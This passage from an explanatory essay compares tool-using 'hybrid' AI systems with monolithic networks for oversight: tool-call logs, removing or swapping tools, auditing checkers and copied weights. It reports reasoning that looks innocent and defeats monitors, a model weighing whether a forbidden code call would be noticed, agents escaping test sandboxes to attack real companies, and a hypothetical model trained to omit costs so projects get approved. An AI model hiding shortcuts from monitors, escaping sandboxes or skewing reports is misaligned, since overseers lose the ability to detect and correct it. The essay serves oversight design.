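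Google could notice the change because the solutions gave it evidence from outside the reasoning. A log of tool calls also provides such evidence. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue that something had gone wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading laboratories, called written reasoning a promising but possibly fragile source of evidence and recommended using it alongside other safety methods.

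A penalty could also teach a model to make its calls look innocent, but a shortcut is harder to keep out of the calls than out of the reasoning. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning. If the shortcut is to open a file with the expected answers, some line of code has to open that file, and the log will contain that line, perhaps in a disguised form. This protection is much weaker for pure calculation, because the model may be able to do the calculation in its weights and skip the call.

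A model's reasoning sometimes refers to the log. OpenAI published the reasoning of a model whose instructions prohibited using code for intermediate calculations. The reasoning included the option of using code anyway and the question of whether anyone would know. It concluded that people would see the executed code and that it was better to obey. In this one example, the record seems to have prevented a forbidden call, though it would not have stopped the model from doing the same calculation silently.

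### Unplugging the tool

If the operator unplugs the interpreter, the hybrid box loses whatever its model can't do alone. The monolithic box has no separate program to unplug, though its operator could switch off the whole system or retrain the network in the hope of removing one skill.

How much the hybrid loses when its tool is removed depends on why it needed the tool. Sun and colleagues distinguish tasks that need one because the computation is too large, because the model lacks the knowledge, or because the model can't carry out the steps reliably. Removing an interpreter makes it impractical to run a program of several million steps. Removing a search engine cuts off access to facts that aren't in the weights. If the model can't carry out the steps reliably, removing the tool lowers the success rate, but someone who can recognise a right answer may still get one by trying repeatedly.

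For other tasks, the loss is close to zero. Guo and colleagues ran DeepEyesV2 and Thyme normally, then again with a prompt that banned code. The table covers questions where the model called a tool in the normal run.

| Result | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| Wrong both times | 29.0% | 20.3% |

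DeepEyesV2 was right on 61.6% of these questions with its tools and 61.7% without them, so an operator could have taken the tools away without measurably reducing its accuracy. Guo and colleagues report that 93.2% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were also solvable without them, but that count includes problems solved by a second model, trained on similar data without tools. Based on the table, DeepEyesV2 by itself still solved about 85% of those problems without tools, and it gained as many new successes as it lost.

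Removing a tool can improve a system's results. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares models that never call a tool with models that always do. When the model already did well without the tool, calling it made the result worse 32% of the time.

A sudden collapse, like the one in the Countdown experiments, may also mean only that the model has stopped using an ability it still has. The operator should briefly retrain a copy without the tool before concluding that the ability is gone.

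Even if removing the checker makes a model less capable, the loss may not last. If the tool is common, users or the model itself can find another copy. Later training may also teach the network to do some of the checking itself. The restriction lasts only while the operator controls all access to the tool and the weights don't change.

Several incidents in 2026 show how easily a route to outside systems can stay open. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) reports that a testing partner's configuration mistake let Gemini attack real companies during a test. UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in a test of hacking skills, because a real attacker would have it, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real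 people and systems. AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind, and before resuming them it tightened internet access and began monitoring runs as they happen.

AISI's new controls limit what an agent can reach. These limits are more reliable than limits on calculation, because training can't give a network an internet connection. They also work equally well on both boxes.

The hybrid gives its operator a chance to intervene at each call. In Liu and colleagues' system, a small separate program reads the conversation so far and the proposed call, then either runs the call or returns a message that it was skipped. This cut the number of calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question and kept average accuracy about the same. The program's purpose was to save computation, but a permission check could run at the same point. When a network calculates in its weights, outside software has no corresponding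 point at which to intervene.

### Connecting a different tool

If a fault in the interpreter makes it return wrong products for numbers of more than 20 digits, the operator of the hybrid box can install a corrected version without changing any weights, and the next query gets the right answer. If the network in the monolithic box has learned the same fault, its developers have to train it again. That training can damage other skills, as it did when Cheng and colleagues' model got worse at working alone.

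An exception is a network into which engineers have built a processor by setting the weights directly. They know which layers contain the processor, so they can test that part and perhaps replace it. A checker is easy to repair when it is a separate, known component, and the simplest way to ensure this is to keep it in a different program.

A better tool helps only if the model uses it well. A model trained on short tool outputs may misread a long report from a more capable program, and a model that ignores its calculator gains nothing from a more accurate calculator.

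The same connection also lets someone install a worse tool, and models can rely heavily on a tool's output even when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues gave a model pictures of objects along with text presented as the output of an object detector. When the text correctly reported the object, the model gave an average probability of 0.993 that the object was visible. When the text falsely reported that the detector had found nothing, the average fell to 0.142, although the pictures still showed the object. Telling the model to distrust reports that contradicted the picture raised the average only to 0.461.

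The weights were identical in all these tests, so whoever controls the tool has a great deal of control over the hybrid's answers. This is useful for repairs but dangerous if an attacker gains that control. An attacker would have to change the monolithic box's network or what it reads to tamper with it in this way. The hybrid's operator therefore has to protect the interpreter as carefully as the weights.

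### Auditing the checker by itself

An outside checker is an ordinary program, so engineers can read its source code, run it on problems with known answers, and compare its results with those of an independently written checker. Their findings remain valid after developers retrain the model, because retraining doesn't change the checker. Developers do have to test each new version of the model again. The retrained model may send kinds of query that the audit didn't cover, so auditors should compare its new queries with the cases they tested.

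The audit covers only the execution of the query. The model still constructs the query, as in Somov and colleagues' experiments, and decides what to do with the result. If an answer depends on the query, then

chance of a right answer = chance of a right query × chance of a right result × chance of using it correctly

where each chance assumes that the earlier stages went well. Suppose a model writes the right query 90% of the time and uses a correct result properly 95% of the time. With an exact checker, the middle factor is 1 and the system is right 85.5% of the time. A network that executes the query itself with 99% reliability is right 84.6% of the time, so the checker adds less than a point. If the computation is long and the network gets through it only half the time, it is right 42.8% of the time and the checker doubles its score. An exact checker therefore adds most where execution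 is the weak stage.

For example, a company asks whether a project with five costs fits a budget of $1,000. The model leaves out a cost of $120 and sends the other four to the interpreter. The interpreter correctly returns $940, and the model reports that the project fits. Another model sends all five, gets $1,060 and reports that the project fits anyway. Auditing the interpreter could not have prevented either mistake, but someone who reads the log can find both by comparing the query with the list of costs and the result with the answer. If a network did the addition in its weights, that person could redo the sum and find that the answer is wrong, but couldn't tell which of these mistakes had caused it.

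An audit also doesn't show what the system is trying to achieve. An interpreter calculates interest correctly whether the user is an accountant or a fraudster. If the model leaves out the fifth cost because someone has trained it to get projects approved, the four remaining costs still add up to $940. People may become suspicious if the log shows the same kind of cost missing again and again, but they still have to find out why the model leaves it out.

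### Moving the weights elsewhere

Finally, if someone copies the model in the hybrid box and runs it in another building, then, as with stolen weights, the copy is weaker than the original only if the tool is hard to get. A copy of the model in the monolithic box keeps all of the original's abilities wherever it runs.

The copy of the hybrid also lacks everything else that made the original easier to oversee. The original operator's log doesn't record what the copy does, and disconnecting the original interpreter no longer affects it. The audit describes the original interpreter, but the new operator may have installed a different one. These advantages depend on how someone runs the system, not on the model itself. They are most useful when the developer keeps the weights and sells access to the model, and least useful when anyone can download the weights.

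### Where the two systems differ

The table compares a hybrid with a monolithic system that gives the same answers.

| Risk question | Do the systems differ? | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: what can it do if nobody interferes? | Usually not | A hybrid can do less if its tool is scarce and it can't get access. A monolithic system can do less if the work is too long for a network. |
| Record: can people see how it reached a result? | Yes | The operator keeps the tool's log, and the model sends the work to the tool instead of doing it in its weights. |
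| Restriction: can people remove one ability? | Sometimes | The weights can't do the work alone, and neither the system nor its users have another route to the tool. Limits on internet access and other ways of acting work on both systems. |
| Correctness: can people rely on the result? | Yes, for the answer to the query | The checker is sound and nobody has tampered with it. People still have to check the query and how the model used the answer. |
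| Aims: what is it trying to achieve? | No | An exact checker doesn't test aims in either system, though a hybrid's log may contain clues. |
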